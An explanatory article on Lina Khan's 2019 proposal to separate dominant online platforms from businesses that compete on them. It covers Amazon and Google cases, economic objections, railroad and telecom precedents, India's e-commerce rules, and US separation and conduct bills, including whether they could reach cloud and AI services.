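# Lina Khan's "The Separation of Platforms and Commerce" and its use in AI policy

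## What is wrong with a company running a market and also selling in it?

*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, published in the Columbia Law Review in May 2019, examines companies that control an important online market and also sell there in competition with businesses that cannot easily go elsewhere. Lina Khan, an American legal scholar, proposed that lawmakers and regulators again consider keeping those two roles apart, as American law once did for railroads, banks and telephone companies.

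Khan was then an academic fellow at Columbia Law School, already known for "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", a January 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal. *Lina M. Khan On Structural Separation* (2019), a post on DSHR's Blog, credited that article with much of the new public attention to antitrust, the body of law that protects competition. From 2021 to January 2025 she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. There she took up the partnerships between cloud-computing companies and AI developers, a newer case of the same concern.

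A platform is a service through which other businesses reach their customers, such as a marketplace, an app store or a search engine. The sellers, developers and publishers who need it are its dependent businesses. A firm is vertically integrated when it owns successive or complementary stages of a business, such as a marketplace and some of the goods sold on it. A platform that integrates in this way competes with its own dependent businesses, which gives it a conflict of interest.

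Khan describes two ways a platform can exploit the conflict of interest between running a market and selling in it. The first is discrimination, in which the platform treats rivals worse than its own products. People often call this self-preferencing when they are emphasizing the favored products. The second is information appropriation, in which the platform uses data gathered from the businesses that depend on it to compete against them. A behavioral remedy would forbid such conduct but leave the company intact, while a structural remedy would change what the company may own or run so that it no longer has the same reason to misbehave.

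### Amazon as host and seller

Amazon began as a retailer that bought goods wholesale and resold them. In 1999 it opened auction and fixed-price services to outside merchants, and these grew into Amazon Marketplace. Merchants there pay a monthly or per-item charge plus a percentage of each sale. According to Khan, such fees brought Amazon $42.75 billion in 2018, about 18% of its net sales.

Many merchants feel they have to sell on Amazon. Khan cites a March 2019 estimate that Amazon captured 52.4% of US online retail spending (another, from July 2018, put the share at 49%). Some merchants who also list their goods on other sites make up to 90% of their sales on Amazon. Khan adds in a footnote that an antitrust case would probably consider a much narrower market than "online retail", so neither percentage is enough to establish whether Amazon is legally a monopolist.

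As host, Amazon records what happens on every merchant's page. It can tell which goods a shopper clicked on but didn't buy, what price change led to a purchase, and how long the cursor rested on an item. Khan compares this to a mall owner who knows which goods in each store caught customers' attention, which ones they left in their carts, and the store's complete sales figures.

Amazon competes with these merchants by reselling other manufacturers' goods, often the same items the merchants offer. Since 2009 it has also sold goods under its own labels, at first mostly batteries and cables. By 2019 it had around 137 such brands, and analysts estimated their 2018 sales at $7.5 billion.

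Finally, Amazon decides whose offer the shopper sees first. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that its ranking formula ignored shipping costs for Amazon's own goods and for those of merchants who bought its warehousing and delivery service. This placed their offers above cheaper ones. According to an estimate in the same report, about 82% of Amazon's sales went to the top listing, so a merchant who loses that spot loses most of the sales.

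In one press account cited in Khan's article, an Amazon merchant was selling Pillow Pets, stuffed-animal pillows modeled on football mascots, at up to a hundred a day. Just before the holiday season, the merchant noticed that Amazon had begun offering the same pillows at the same price, with featured placement. The merchant's sales fell to twenty a day. In another account, up to thirty sellers competed to supply a type of replacement water filter. Amazon then began enforcing the brand's minimum advertised price and expelled sellers who went below it. Amazon became the only seller of the filter on its site and steadily raised the price.

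Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tried to measure how often Amazon starts selling the same products as its merchants and who loses overall, which stories like these cannot show. In June 2013 they sampled products in electronics, home and garden, toys and sports, and kept 163,853 that only outside merchants were selling. By April 2014, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It tended to choose products with strong demand, good reviews and higher prices, and to avoid those whose merchants put more work into answering customers' questions.

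Because Amazon had entered the more successful products, comparing them with all the others would be misleading. Zhu and Liu therefore matched each one with a similar product that Amazon had not entered, and compared the two groups in the second round. Prices and customer ratings were about the same. Shipping cost $1.84 less on average where Amazon had entered, and those products sold better. The merchants did worse. Over 40% of products lost their original merchant between the two checks, but the rate was 6 percentage points higher where Amazon had entered. Affected merchants also cut the total number of products they offered on Amazon by about 24% relative to unaffected ones.

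The study is mixed evidence for Khan, who cites its finding that merchants become discouraged. Shoppers got cheaper delivery, and Zhu and Liu say that consumer welfare may have risen. They also suggest that discouraged merchants may bring fewer new products to the site, but they could not test that with ten months of data. Their study covers only cases where Amazon sold the very same product, so it does not measure own-brand copying. Later research has not settled the matter. In *Friends or foes?*, a survey of studies of platforms that enter the markets of businesses that depend on them, Zhu calls both the motives and the effects "multifaceted". UCLA Anderson Review notes that some researchers found that successful sellers were pushed out, while others found the opposite.

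It is also hard to prove that Amazon chose its targets with merchants' private data. Zhu and Liu point out that Amazon's purchasing staff could have browsed the sales ranks and customer reviews that the company publishes. They still think coincidence is unlikely, partly because current and former executives had told the journalist Brad Stone that Amazon used its marketplace to learn which products to sell. Hovenkamp records in the Yale Law Journal that in November 2020 the European Commission sent Amazon a statement of objections, which is a formal charge but not a finding, over its use of non-public seller data.

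### Google's search results

Google is one example where investigators saw the company's internal documents. Its general search engine, which covers the whole web, handled about 88% of US searches in 2019. "Vertical" search sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor, which cover one subject like local businesses or travel, need Google to send them visitors. From 2005, Google invested in its own competing services.

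The FTC investigated Google, and its competition staff wrote a memorandum in August 2012. The agency accidentally released the even-numbered pages to the Wall Street Journal in 2015. In Khan's account of the memo, Google placed its own specialized results at or near the top of the page and gave them eye-catching displays that it did not offer to rivals. Many rivals suffered a "significant loss of traffic". The staff concluded that Google had acted at least partly from fear that better specialized sites would draw away searches and the advertising that came with them.

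Google also copied material from these sites, including the customer reviews they had collected, to fill out its own services. When rivals objected, Google made them choose between allowing the copying and disappearing from its search results. FTC staff thought this would weaken the rivals' incentive to invest in new content, and recommended that the agency condemn it as unlawful. In all, they recommended suing Google on three grounds. In January 2013, the commissioners accepted a voluntary settlement instead. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own comparison-shopping service.

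Google's appropriation was cruder than Amazon's. The reviews it took were on public web pages, and Google had power over their owners because it could hide those pages in its search results.

### Products that nobody makes

The staff's worry about investment is also Khan's main economic argument. People deciding whether to develop or fund a product weigh the likely reward against the risk. If they expect the platform to copy a successful product or push it down the rankings, the likely reward shrinks, and some will not go ahead. Even uncertainty about the platform's behavior can deter them. This loss would not show up in the prices of products already on sale, which is what Zhu and Liu could observe.

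Some evidence suggests that platforms discourage investment when they compete with the businesses that use them. Investors told reporters that they would not fund start-ups in a "kill-zone" around the largest technology companies. Khan also cites a working paper by Wen Wen and Feng Zhu on Android, Google's phone operating system. The paper found that developers cut updates to affected apps by 5% when Google threatened to enter their market and by 8% when it did enter. They moved their effort to other apps, which could mean less wasteful duplication as well as less competition. But US venture capital investment passed $100 billion in 2018, and a report that Facebook commissioned found no harm to start-up funding. Khan writes that so many things influence investment that only close study of particular markets could establish the cause, and she does not claim that the totals prove her case.

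### Why a grocer is different

Supermarkets have long sold their own brands next to those of their suppliers, and they know which products sell. If the conflict of interest is so harmful, it seems supermarkets should have to stop too. Khan gives two reasons for treating platforms differently.

The first concerns data. A large store can track what customers buy and how each brand is doing. An online platform can also track what they almost bought, including goods it does not sell itself. More detailed data is more useful to a competitor, so the company running the platform is more tempted to use it and can choose more precisely which products to copy or demote in the rankings.

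Khan regards discrimination and appropriation as harmful only when the firm responsible is a bottleneck, leaving sellers no other route to customers, and its position is likely to last. A food manufacturer whom one grocer treats badly can usually sell through another. Khan therefore says in a footnote that a grocer's own brands are unlikely to do similar harm. She expects bottlenecks to last longer online, because a service with the most users tends to attract more of them, and their data help to improve it.

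The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on facts about each market. A grocer that dominated a region might fail the same test, and a marketplace whose merchants could easily move to Walmart or eBay might pass it. A merchant who makes 90% of sales on Amazon is in a very different position from one who makes 30% there.

### Would a platform want to harm its own sellers?

The main economic objection is that a monopolist has nothing to gain from this behavior. Antitrust scholars of the Chicago School, among them Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that products used together can yield only one monopoly profit, and that a firm with a monopoly over one of them can already collect all of it. Economists call this the single monopoly profit theory, and Khan explains it using the example of nuts and bolts.

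Suppose a hundred buyers would each pay $10 for a nut and a bolt together, but nothing for either alone. Each part costs $2 to make. Competing firms sell nuts at $2, and one company has a monopoly on bolts. It can charge $8 for a bolt, bringing the buyer's total to $10, and earn 100 × ($8 − $2) = $600. If it takes over the nut business as well, the pair still sells for $10 and costs $4 to make, so it still earns 100 × ($10 − $4) = $600. Any dollar it adds to the price of nuts has to come off the price of bolts, so it has no reason to drive out the other nut makers.

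A related but stronger claim is that a platform should welcome other firms and treat them well, because their good products make the platform more attractive and it can charge more for access to those products. On this view, Amazon would be foolish to mistreat its merchants.

Khan replies that later economists found the theory decisive only under narrow conditions. The monopolist must be unregulated and safe from new competitors, customers must use the two products in fixed proportions, and the second market must be perfectly competitive. If any of these conditions fails, the result can change. Suppose 50 other buyers want only nuts and would pay up to $5 each. While rivals sell nuts at $2, the bolt company earns nothing from these buyers. With the rivals gone, it can charge $5 for a nut and $5 for a bolt. The first 100 buyers still pay $10 a pair, which yields a profit of $600, and the other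 50 add 50 × ($5 − $2) = $150.

For this to work, the company must be able to stop its bolt customers from buying rival nuts, and the rivals must need those customers to survive. Khan therefore limits this exception to markets with economies of scale or network effects, where a firm that loses much of its volume may have to leave the market. She describes two other exceptions. A platform may exclude some products from a basic version of its service so it can charge more for the full version. Or the second market may bring in outside money, such as advertising revenue, that the platform cannot collect through its own price.

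Google is a good example of the last of these. Its users pay nothing to search, so it cannot raise the price of searching when another site's restaurant reviews make its results more useful. But it can show more advertisements and gather more data if it keeps users on its own pages. It may lose some users if its results get worse, but Khan argues that quiet discrimination limits this loss because people often cannot tell who is to blame. For example, if Apple held up improvements to Spotify's music app, iPhone owners might well blame Spotify. She says that whether Google gains more than it loses is an empirical question that the theory of exceptions cannot settle.

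Amazon is a harder case for Khan's argument, since it takes a percentage of every merchant's sale and could collect more when a product does well. Zhu and Liu offer a practical reason why it might still sell the product itself. Amazon sets its percentage by category, from 6% on computers to 45% on accessories for its own Kindle devices, and it could hardly negotiate a separate rate for each new product. Under a uniform rate, the merchant keeps much of the profit on an unusually successful product, and Amazon can get at that profit by selling the product too. This would explain why Amazon chooses popular products to sell. It does not show that Amazon gains by driving away merchants, whose fees are a large part of its income.

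## Why separate companies instead of policing their conduct?

Khan objects to behavioral remedies because they leave a company's incentives unchanged. If a platform earns more by favoring its own products, it will keep looking for ways to do so, and someone has to catch it each time.

Khan also lists four drawbacks of such remedies, taken from a 2004 US Justice Department guide to merger remedies. Officials have to monitor the company. The company may follow the wording of an order while evading its purpose, for example by cutting quality when it may not raise prices. The order may stop it from doing things that would have helped customers. It may also prevent the company from adapting when the market changes.

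Khan expects policing conduct to be harder online, where regulators know much less than the company about what it is doing. She is especially doubtful about information firewalls, which bar one part of a firm from passing data to another. Digital companies make much of their money by combining data, so a firewall requires them to give up something valuable, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they comply.

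### Google's flight data and Comcast's channel list

In 2011, the Justice Department allowed Google to buy ITA, whose QPX software ran customized flight searches for airlines and online travel agents, on two conditions. The purchase would make Google a supplier to travel-search sites that competed with it, so Google had to set up internal firewalls to protect those rivals' information. It also could not use exclusive contracts to cut rivals off from airlines' seat and booking data. One commentary warned that a comprehensive order of this kind would be hard to design, but the court approved it.

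The public does not know whether the firewall worked. A year after the order expired, Google shut down its QPX API, which let other companies' software request flight information. The case is weak evidence that firewalls fail, but it illustrates how little the public may learn about whether one has worked.

Comcast, a cable company, was easier to watch. When Comcast acquired NBC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone companies, required it to treat independent news channels fairly in its channel lineup. In June 2011, Bloomberg complained that Comcast had grouped Bloomberg's financial news channel with an unfavorable set of channels. The FCC sided with Bloomberg in May 2012. But even though Bloomberg was wealthy and any subscriber could see the lineup, the FCC did not reach a final decision until 2013, more than two years after the complaint.

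The economists Kevin Caves and Hal Singer proposed a special tribunal to hear complaints against digital platforms. They modeled it on one for cable channels that resolves disputes in about half the time a federal monopolization case takes. Khan replies that a small merchant may never find out that a platform has demoted its products. A merchant that does find out would have to bring a case against its most important business partner, which could retaliate.

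### Railroads and coal

Congress faced a similar problem with the railroads. By 1900, a handful of them had captured the market for anthracite, a hard coal, and six firms owned 90% of the supply. Independent mine owners complained that the railroads would not give them enough cars to ship their coal. Congress had already outlawed this kind of discrimination in the Interstate Commerce Act, but it continued.

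The Hepburn Act of 1906 therefore included a "commodities clause", which barred a railroad from carrying across state lines any article it had manufactured, mined or produced, or in which it had any direct or indirect interest. The clause exempted timber and supplies the railroad itself needed. The original bill would also have covered pipelines, but the oil and gas industry persuaded Congress to limit it to railroads.

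Many railroads had bought their mines with encouragement from states such as Pennsylvania, and they fought the law. The Attorney General sued six railroads that had kept their coal interests. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the clause but read it narrowly. A railroad could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before moving it. It could also carry coal owned by a genuinely separate company in which it held stock. Justice John Harlan warned in dissent that railroads would use these arrangements to defeat the law's purpose.

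In later cases, the Court looked at how the companies actually behaved. In 1911 it ruled against a railroad that had used its shares to run a coal company as if it were a department of the railroad. In 1915 it considered a coal company that a railroad had spun off. The two still shared directors and an office building, the railroad's vice president was the coal company's president, and the railroad dictated a contract that effectively kept the coal company from dealing with anyone else. The Court held that they were not trading at arm's length. By 1920 the Court was looking at who controlled the business rather than who formally held the shares, and it ordered a full separation where one holding company owned both a railroad and a coal company.

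This history supports Khan's distrust of conduct rules, but the separation took fourteen years of litigation to define. Railroads also still dominated the coal trade afterward. Some observers blamed this partly on J.P. Morgan and other large banks that controlled interests in both industries.

### Other separations and their purposes

Banking law followed a similar course. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred companies that owned two or more banks from most other businesses. The largest banks got around the ban by forming holding companies with only one bank, until Congress extended it to those companies in 1970.

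In 1970, the FCC barred the three national television networks from syndicating their own programs and from taking a financial interest in the independent productions they aired. It ended the rules in 1995, after cable, video recorders and satellite broadcasting had given producers other ways to reach viewers.

In 1971 the FCC adopted a policy of "maximum separation", which let the larger telephone companies enter data processing only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. The 1982 settlement that broke up AT&T went further. It required AT&T to give up its local telephone companies so that they would have no reason to favor AT&T's other businesses. A federal judge administered the settlement for twelve years, so a structural remedy can still require court supervision.

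Khan finds six goals behind these laws:

- removing conflicts of interest
- stopping companies from using protected profits to enter new markets
- keeping essential systems stable
- promoting diversity, as in television programming
- preventing excessive concentration of power
- making rules easy to administer

Most of the separations also came with a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. Khan sees the two as complements. A platform that sells nothing itself could still agree by contract to favor one merchant over another, so it would need a rule against discrimination.

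### Khan's test

Khan would separate a platform from its other businesses only if it met the two conditions that set platforms apart from grocers: it is a dominant gatekeeper, and its dominance is likely to last. She would look at how much a business would lose by avoiding the platform, and at what protects the platform from new competitors. The ban would cover only activities that put the platform in direct competition with the businesses using it. Google, for example, could still enter a market unrelated to search.

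A lawmaker could then require separate affiliates or separate owners. Under the weaker rule, Alphabet, Google's parent company, could keep both its search engine and a restaurant-review service, but would have to run them as independent units and could not favor its own service. Under the stronger rule, it would have to sell or spin off one. Khan doubts that affiliates would be enough, because they need the same firewalls that she considers hard to monitor. She would make the platform prove that keeping an affiliate was harmless. She also wants a review every two to three years, since the bottleneck that justified a rule may disappear.

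Khan admits that "platform" is hard to define, and that any definition will include some companies it should not and miss others that belong. It can also be hard to tell where a platform ends. In its antitrust case, Microsoft argued that its web browser was part of Windows, and the makers of a phone operating system could say the same about many apps. Khan suggests asking whether consumers want to choose the two products separately. She concludes that closer study may show that relatively few situations call for separation.

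### What separation might cost

Separating companies can raise prices. When two companies with market power each add a profit margin to the same product, the buyer can pay more than if one company handled both stages. Suppose a product costs $2 to make. It would sell 10,000 units if it were free, and 1,000 fewer for every dollar added to the price. A single company would charge $6, sell 4,000 units and earn $16,000. If one company makes the product and another sells it, the maker does best by charging the seller $6, and the seller then does best by charging customers $8. They sell only 2,000 units and earn $12,000 between them, so the customers and the companies are both worse off.

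Khan accepts that separation could lose savings of this kind, and says they must be weighed against the new products that merchants and developers would create if they felt safer. She also cites a working paper by Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall, who found that removing a double markup on one product can hurt consumers when a company sells more than one, because it may change the prices of its other products.

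Khan also grants that platforms might invest less if they could not profit from neighboring markets. She responds that outsiders are more likely to produce radical innovations, and that established companies often innovate because outsiders threaten them. She adds that the balance will vary by industry, which is a reason to study each market separately.

The law professor Daniel Sokol argued that limits on acquisitions would discourage start-ups, whose investors often hope to sell to a large technology company. Khan notes that Sokol was counsel at a law firm whose clients included Google. She replies that her rule would block a purchase only when the start-up competed in a marketplace that the buyer controlled. For example, Amazon could not buy a brand that sold on Amazon, but another company could. The rule would still remove what may be the highest bidder for some start-ups, but Khan calls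 the net effect on innovation "ambiguous at worst".

### Can a court break up a platform well?

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), called forced separation of Amazon "egregious and harmful overkill". He thinks Amazon's own products mainly compete with large, high-margin brands such as Duracell and lower their prices, though he knew of no study that had tested this. He also points out that Amazon can copy a product without hosting it, since anyone can buy one and take it apart. If the law forbade Amazon to compete with its merchants, Amazon might drop their products and sell only its own.

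Hovenkamp also doubts that splitting a company along the lines of its divisions creates competition. If one manufacturer makes 80% of the world's toasters and 75% of its blenders, separating the two businesses produces two dominant manufacturers. Hovenkamp is right about this example, but Khan is trying to solve a different problem. Her separation would remove the reason for Amazon's marketplace to mistreat the merchants who use it, even though it would not give the marketplace a new rival.

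Hovenkamp prefers narrow injunctions, citing college football as an example. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on how many nationally televised games a team could play, and the number of televised games soon rose from 89 a year to more than 200. That remedy was easy to enforce because anyone could see which games were on television. Working out why a search algorithm has moved a product down the page is much harder. Hovenkamp accepts that an order forcing a company to deal with its rivals can turn a court into a regulator, and that the argument for a structural remedy is stronger in such cases. He also considers the AT&T breakup a success because it opened long-distance service and telephone equipment to competition while leaving local service intact.

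In *In Defense of Breakups* (2020), law professor Rory Van Loo disputed the claim that breakups are too difficult. He argued that the expertise already exists because companies routinely sell or spin off parts of themselves. Hovenkamp, who is critical of most calls for breakups, describes the article as "somewhat more sensitive" to administration. But a company that splits itself up voluntarily chooses where to divide and wants the result to succeed, while a platform under a court order may not want the split or its success.

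### Economic models of a ban

Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, modeled a platform that hosts merchants and also sells its own products. Shoppers can discover a product there and then buy it elsewhere. They found that banning platforms from doing both can hurt consumers and reduce total welfare, even if the platform would otherwise copy products and promote its own versions. According to the summary in *A Model of Competitive Assortment Planning Algorithm* (2023), the platform's products hold down the prices merchants can charge, so a ban often helps merchants at shoppers' expense. In the cases Hagiu and colleagues consider most realistic, rules against copying and self-preferencing do better than a ban. This assumes the rules can be enforced, which Khan doubts.

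Other models produce different results because they make different assumptions about commissions. Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, describe conditions under which a platform that sells its own products alongside merchants' can harm both consumers and merchants. If its own product is attractive, the platform can gain by raising merchants' commissions, since some of the customers they lose will buy from the platform. Etro, who disclosed consulting work for Amazon, found that the effect on consumers depends on how sensitive demand is to price. If demand for the platform's products is less sensitive than demand for the merchants' products, the platform charges a lower commission than a pure marketplace would, and consumers gain. If it is more sensitive, the commission is higher and consumers lose.

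A later survey, *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (Etro, 2023), concluded that the conditions for harmful entry are rarely met in recent theory. Part of its argument extends the single monopoly profit theory to platforms, so the dispute over that theory's exceptions applies here too. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) looked at platforms that compete with one another and found that they add their own products mainly to attract buyers.

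A broader separation might also cover services such as delivery. *Seller-Side Tying of Platform Services* (De Cornière, Jerath and Taylor, 2026) models a monopoly platform whose merchants can choose whether to use its delivery service. Too few merchants use it, because differences in service let them compete less on price. Requiring every merchant to use the service increases competition in this model, so a separation that prevented the requirement could leave consumers worse off.

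### India's attempt

India has tried something close to Khan's proposal, though only for foreign-owned marketplaces. Sherman (2018) reported in *New India E-Commerce Rule Undermines Expansion of Foreign Companies Like Amazon* that India already barred these companies from holding their own stock for sale, and they relied on affiliated sellers instead. From February 1, 2019, a new rule prohibited them from selling the products of companies in which they held equity, according to the South China Morning Post's *India tightens e-commerce rules, likely to hit Amazon, Flipkart*. The rule also banned exclusive agreements with sellers. Marketplace Pulse, which covers online retail, reported that a seller also could not buy more than 25% of its goods, by value, from a marketplace's wholesale business.

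Amazon indirectly owned 49% of two of its largest Indian sellers, Cloudtail and Appario, and had to remove hundreds of thousands of their items. About a week later, Cloudtail was back with more than 300,000 products. Amazon had cut its indirect stake to 24%, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Because the stake was below 25%, the seller no longer counted as an Amazon group company, as IFLR's *PRIMER* on the Indian rules explains. American railroads had also kept shares in the coal companies whose goods they carried, until the Supreme Court began asking who actually controlled those companies.

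There appears to be no good study of how the Indian rule affected prices, product choice or independent merchants. A report by the Indian School of Business (2021) drew on discussions with officials, sellers and companies and recommended simpler rules, but did not measure the rule's effects. Internal Amazon documents from 2012 to 2019, obtained by Reuters, showed the company helping a small number of Indian sellers prosper, but they mostly describe the period before the rule. In a 2021 report carried by NDTV, Amazon said it complied with all laws.

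The closest thing to a systematic check is *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). It covers more than 75,000 contests between sellers to be Amazon's default offer for a product, in India, the United States, Germany and France. Amazon, or in India the sellers it partly owned, won over 80% of the contests they entered. The researchers also showed 200 people the competing offers for 60 products. Participants preferred Amazon or its part-owned sellers in 31% of cases, while Amazon's formula chose those sellers in nearly 80%. The study did not compare India before and after the rule, so it cannot show whether the rule made a difference.

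## Did lawmakers or courts adopt separation?

Neither Congress nor a federal court has made a large digital platform give up the businesses that compete on it. A bill that would have required this passed a House committee in 2021 but went no further. Two judges have since ruled that Google illegally held monopolies, and both declined to break it up.

### Elizabeth Warren's plan

Senator Elizabeth Warren published a separation plan, *How We Can Break Up Big Tech*, on March 8, 2019, while running for president and about two months before Khan's article appeared. The plan proposed a new legal category, the "platform utility", which would cover any company with at least $25 billion in annual global revenue that offered the public an online marketplace, an exchange or a platform for connecting third parties.

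Such a company could not own both the platform and a business that operates on it. It would have to deal fairly with all users and could not share data with third parties. Companies with revenue between $90 million and $25 billion would have the same duty of fair dealing, but could still own businesses that operate on their platforms. Regulators, state attorneys general and injured private parties could all sue. A violator would pay a fine of 5% of its annual revenue.

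Warren named Amazon Marketplace, Google Search and Google's advertising exchange as platform utilities. Amazon would have had to give up Amazon Basics, its best-known private label. She also promised to appoint regulators who would use existing law to undo mergers: Amazon's with Whole Foods and Zappos, Facebook's with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google's with Waze, Nest and DoubleClick. Her proposal does not mention Apple, although the App Store seems to fit its definition of a platform utility.

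Khan's article cites Warren's plan, which does not mention Khan. BloombergQuint's *Elizabeth Warren Imagines Big Tech After the Breakup* placed the plan alongside Khan's 2017 article on Amazon and noted that people had been arguing for almost a decade that platforms resemble public utilities. The two proposals are therefore part of the same debate, but this does not establish that Warren got the idea from Khan.

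Warren and Khan also differ on which companies to separate. Warren's test was mostly about size, while Khan would ask whether businesses have another way to reach their customers. Warren's rule would apparently have covered Walmart, which hosts outside sellers on its website and earns far more than $25 billion a year, even though a merchant can do without Walmart much more easily than without Amazon.

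### The House investigation

In June 2019 the House antitrust subcommittee began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and Khan joined its staff as counsel. The staff gathered nearly 1.3 million documents. Their report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (October 2020), gave new examples of information appropriation. Google had used Android to track how people used other companies' apps. Facebook had used its developer tools to find fast-growing apps, which it then bought. A former Amazon employee told the staff that the company used merchants' data to find popular products and copy them.

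The staff recommended that Congress consider structural separation and limits on the markets a dominant firm may enter. They described two forms of separation, separate ownership and separate units within one company, but did not choose between them. They also recommended nondiscrimination rules, as Khan had. According to Fortune (2020), Republicans largely shunned the report.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, repeated the objection that other leading retailers also sell their own products. Its *PPI Statement on Digital Markets Report from House Subcommittee on Antitrust* called the proposals radical and predicted that they would harm consumers. The House staff's report had answered the objection about retailers much as Khan did, by pointing to platforms' better data, and added that merchants with nowhere else to sell cannot refuse to hand that data over.

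### What the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have banned

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State and the subcommittee's vice chair, introduced a separation bill, the *Ending Platform Monopolies Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), on June 11, 2021, with two Democrats and two Republicans. The FTC or the Justice Department would have designated the platforms it covered. To qualify, a platform needed at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States, and an owner with annual sales or a market value above $600 billion. The platform also had to be a "critical trading partner", meaning it could restrict a business's access to its customers or to a tool the business needed to serve them. This last condition brought the bill closer to Khan's test than Warren's plan had been.

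The owner of a designated platform could not also own a business that:

1. used the platform to sell or provide products or services;
2. offered something that other companies had to buy or use to get onto the platform, or to get better placement there; or
3. gave rise to a conflict of interest.

A conflict of interest would have existed if owning the business gave the platform's operator both the incentive and the ability to favor its own products on the platform, or to disadvantage those of a current or potential competitor. The government would not have had to prove that the operator had done either.

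Amazon Basics would have fallen under the first ban because Amazon sells those products on its own marketplace. Amazon would have had to sell the brand, spin it off or remove it from the site. Removing it might not have been enough, because Amazon could still have sold its batteries elsewhere and gained by demoting rival batteries on its marketplace. The same ban would probably have covered Amazon's much larger business of reselling other manufacturers' goods. The second ban could have covered its delivery service if merchants had to use it to get better placement. Amazon could also have complied by closing its marketplace to outside merchants, the outcome Hovenkamp feared.

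### How the committee changed the bill

Later that month, Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, offered a replacement text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3825* (2021) kept the three bans but limited them to ownership and control. It dropped the original's prohibition on a "beneficial interest", which meant access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategy.

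Nadler's text treated holding at least 25% of a company's shares, profits or board seats as control. Amazon stayed below almost the same threshold in India when it cut its stake in Cloudtail to 24%. A company with a 24% stake could still have been covered by Nadler's text if it exercised "substantial control" in another way, but the government would have had to prove that control.

Nadler's substitute made the penalties clearer. The original bill capped the fine at 15% of a company's average daily US revenue or 30% of the daily revenue from the business concerned, whichever was greater, but did not say that the fine would grow with each day of violation. The substitute set a fine of up to 15% of average daily US revenue for each day of violation. A company with $365 billion in US revenue the previous year would have owed up to $150 million a day. It would first have had two years after designation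 to comply.

Both versions barred a platform's directors and employees from also serving at a business it had given up. The railroads had used such shared positions to keep control of coal companies. Under the substitute, each designation lasted ten years unless the platform showed it no longer met the criteria. Khan wanted a review every two or three years.

### Could the bill have covered a cloud service or a chatbot?

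No agency or court applied the bill, so the answer depends on how one reads its definition of an "online platform". The definition covered websites, apps, digital assistants and online services that let users post or interact with content, helped consumers and independent businesses trade with each other, or answered searches and queries that "access or display a large volume of information".

A chatbot seems to fit, since people type queries into it and it draws on a large amount of information. The condition that businesses depend on it is harder to meet. A chatbot that only explains things or drafts letters is probably not a critical trading partner for anyone, but one that recommends products or lets other companies offer services inside it could become one. The $600 billion threshold would have excluded many developers, though not those controlled by a company of that size. A 25% share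 of a developer's profits would have counted as control, which might have mattered for the AI partnerships that the FTC later studied.

Cloud services are less clearly covered. Many companies need rented computing power to serve their customers, so a large cloud provider could easily be a critical trading partner. But renting a server to an online shop is not obviously the same as helping the shop trade with its customers. A court that read "facilitates" broadly might include it. The software marketplaces that cloud providers run are much more clearly covered, because other companies sell their products there.

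### The vote and the objections

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 24, 2021, by 21 votes to 20. The full House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

Experts including Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, had cautioned the subcommittee about the cost and difficulty of separating companies, especially in fast-changing markets. The House staff replied that when a company has grown by buying others, the old boundaries are often still visible. For businesses a company had built itself, they suggested looking for distinct operations, and cited Van Loo on voluntary spin-offs. Their reply is more persuasive for Whole Foods than for Amazon's retail business, which shares a website and much else with the marketplace.

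Jayapal's main reply to those who preferred conduct rules was that Amazon's assurances had proved unreliable. Her office's *Jayapal's Landmark Big Tech Legislation Passes House Judiciary Committee* cited an Amazon lawyer's July 2019 testimony that the company did not use specific seller data to create its own brands. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon had done so. A former employee described the data as "a candy shop" open to everyone. These accounts support Khan's doubts about information firewalls, though they do not show how often employees used the data or how much merchants lost.

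### A bill to regulate conduct instead

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would let platforms keep their businesses but forbid them to abuse their position. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version 16 to 6 in January 2022, but it never became law. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a new version on June 10, 2026. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reported that technology groups opposed it before it was officially announced.

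The U.S. Senate's American Innovation and Choice Online Act would apply to platforms whose owners average at least $175 billion in annual revenue. The platform would also have to reach at least 34% of Americans over the age of 12 each month, or have subscribers in at least 34% of households. Covered platforms could not favor their own products in a way that materially harmed competition, or use business users' nonpublic data to compete with them. They would have to rank products by neutral standards. Fines would run from 1% to 10% of the company's U.S. revenue during the violation.

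Amazon could therefore keep Amazon Basics, but could not push it up the search results or use a merchant's private sales figures to choose the next product. Enforcers would still have to find out whether it had done either. The bill helps a little, since a platform that claims a privacy or security reason for its conduct must produce records made at the time. But the bill defines "data" as information linked to a specific user or customer, so a merchant's total sales of water filters might not be covered, depending on whether the merchant itself counts as a "user". The FTC would have to settle such questions in regulations.

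The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter in Opposition to AICOA S.4746* (2026) argued that the bill restricts companies without requiring proof of market power or harm to competition, and that it would slow AI innovation. The first complaint is partly right, because the bill measures size instead of market power and, for several kinds of conduct, requires the platform to prove that competition did not suffer. For self-preferencing, however, the government must show material harm. The sponsors answered that the bill does not let agencies dictate how companies develop AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*.

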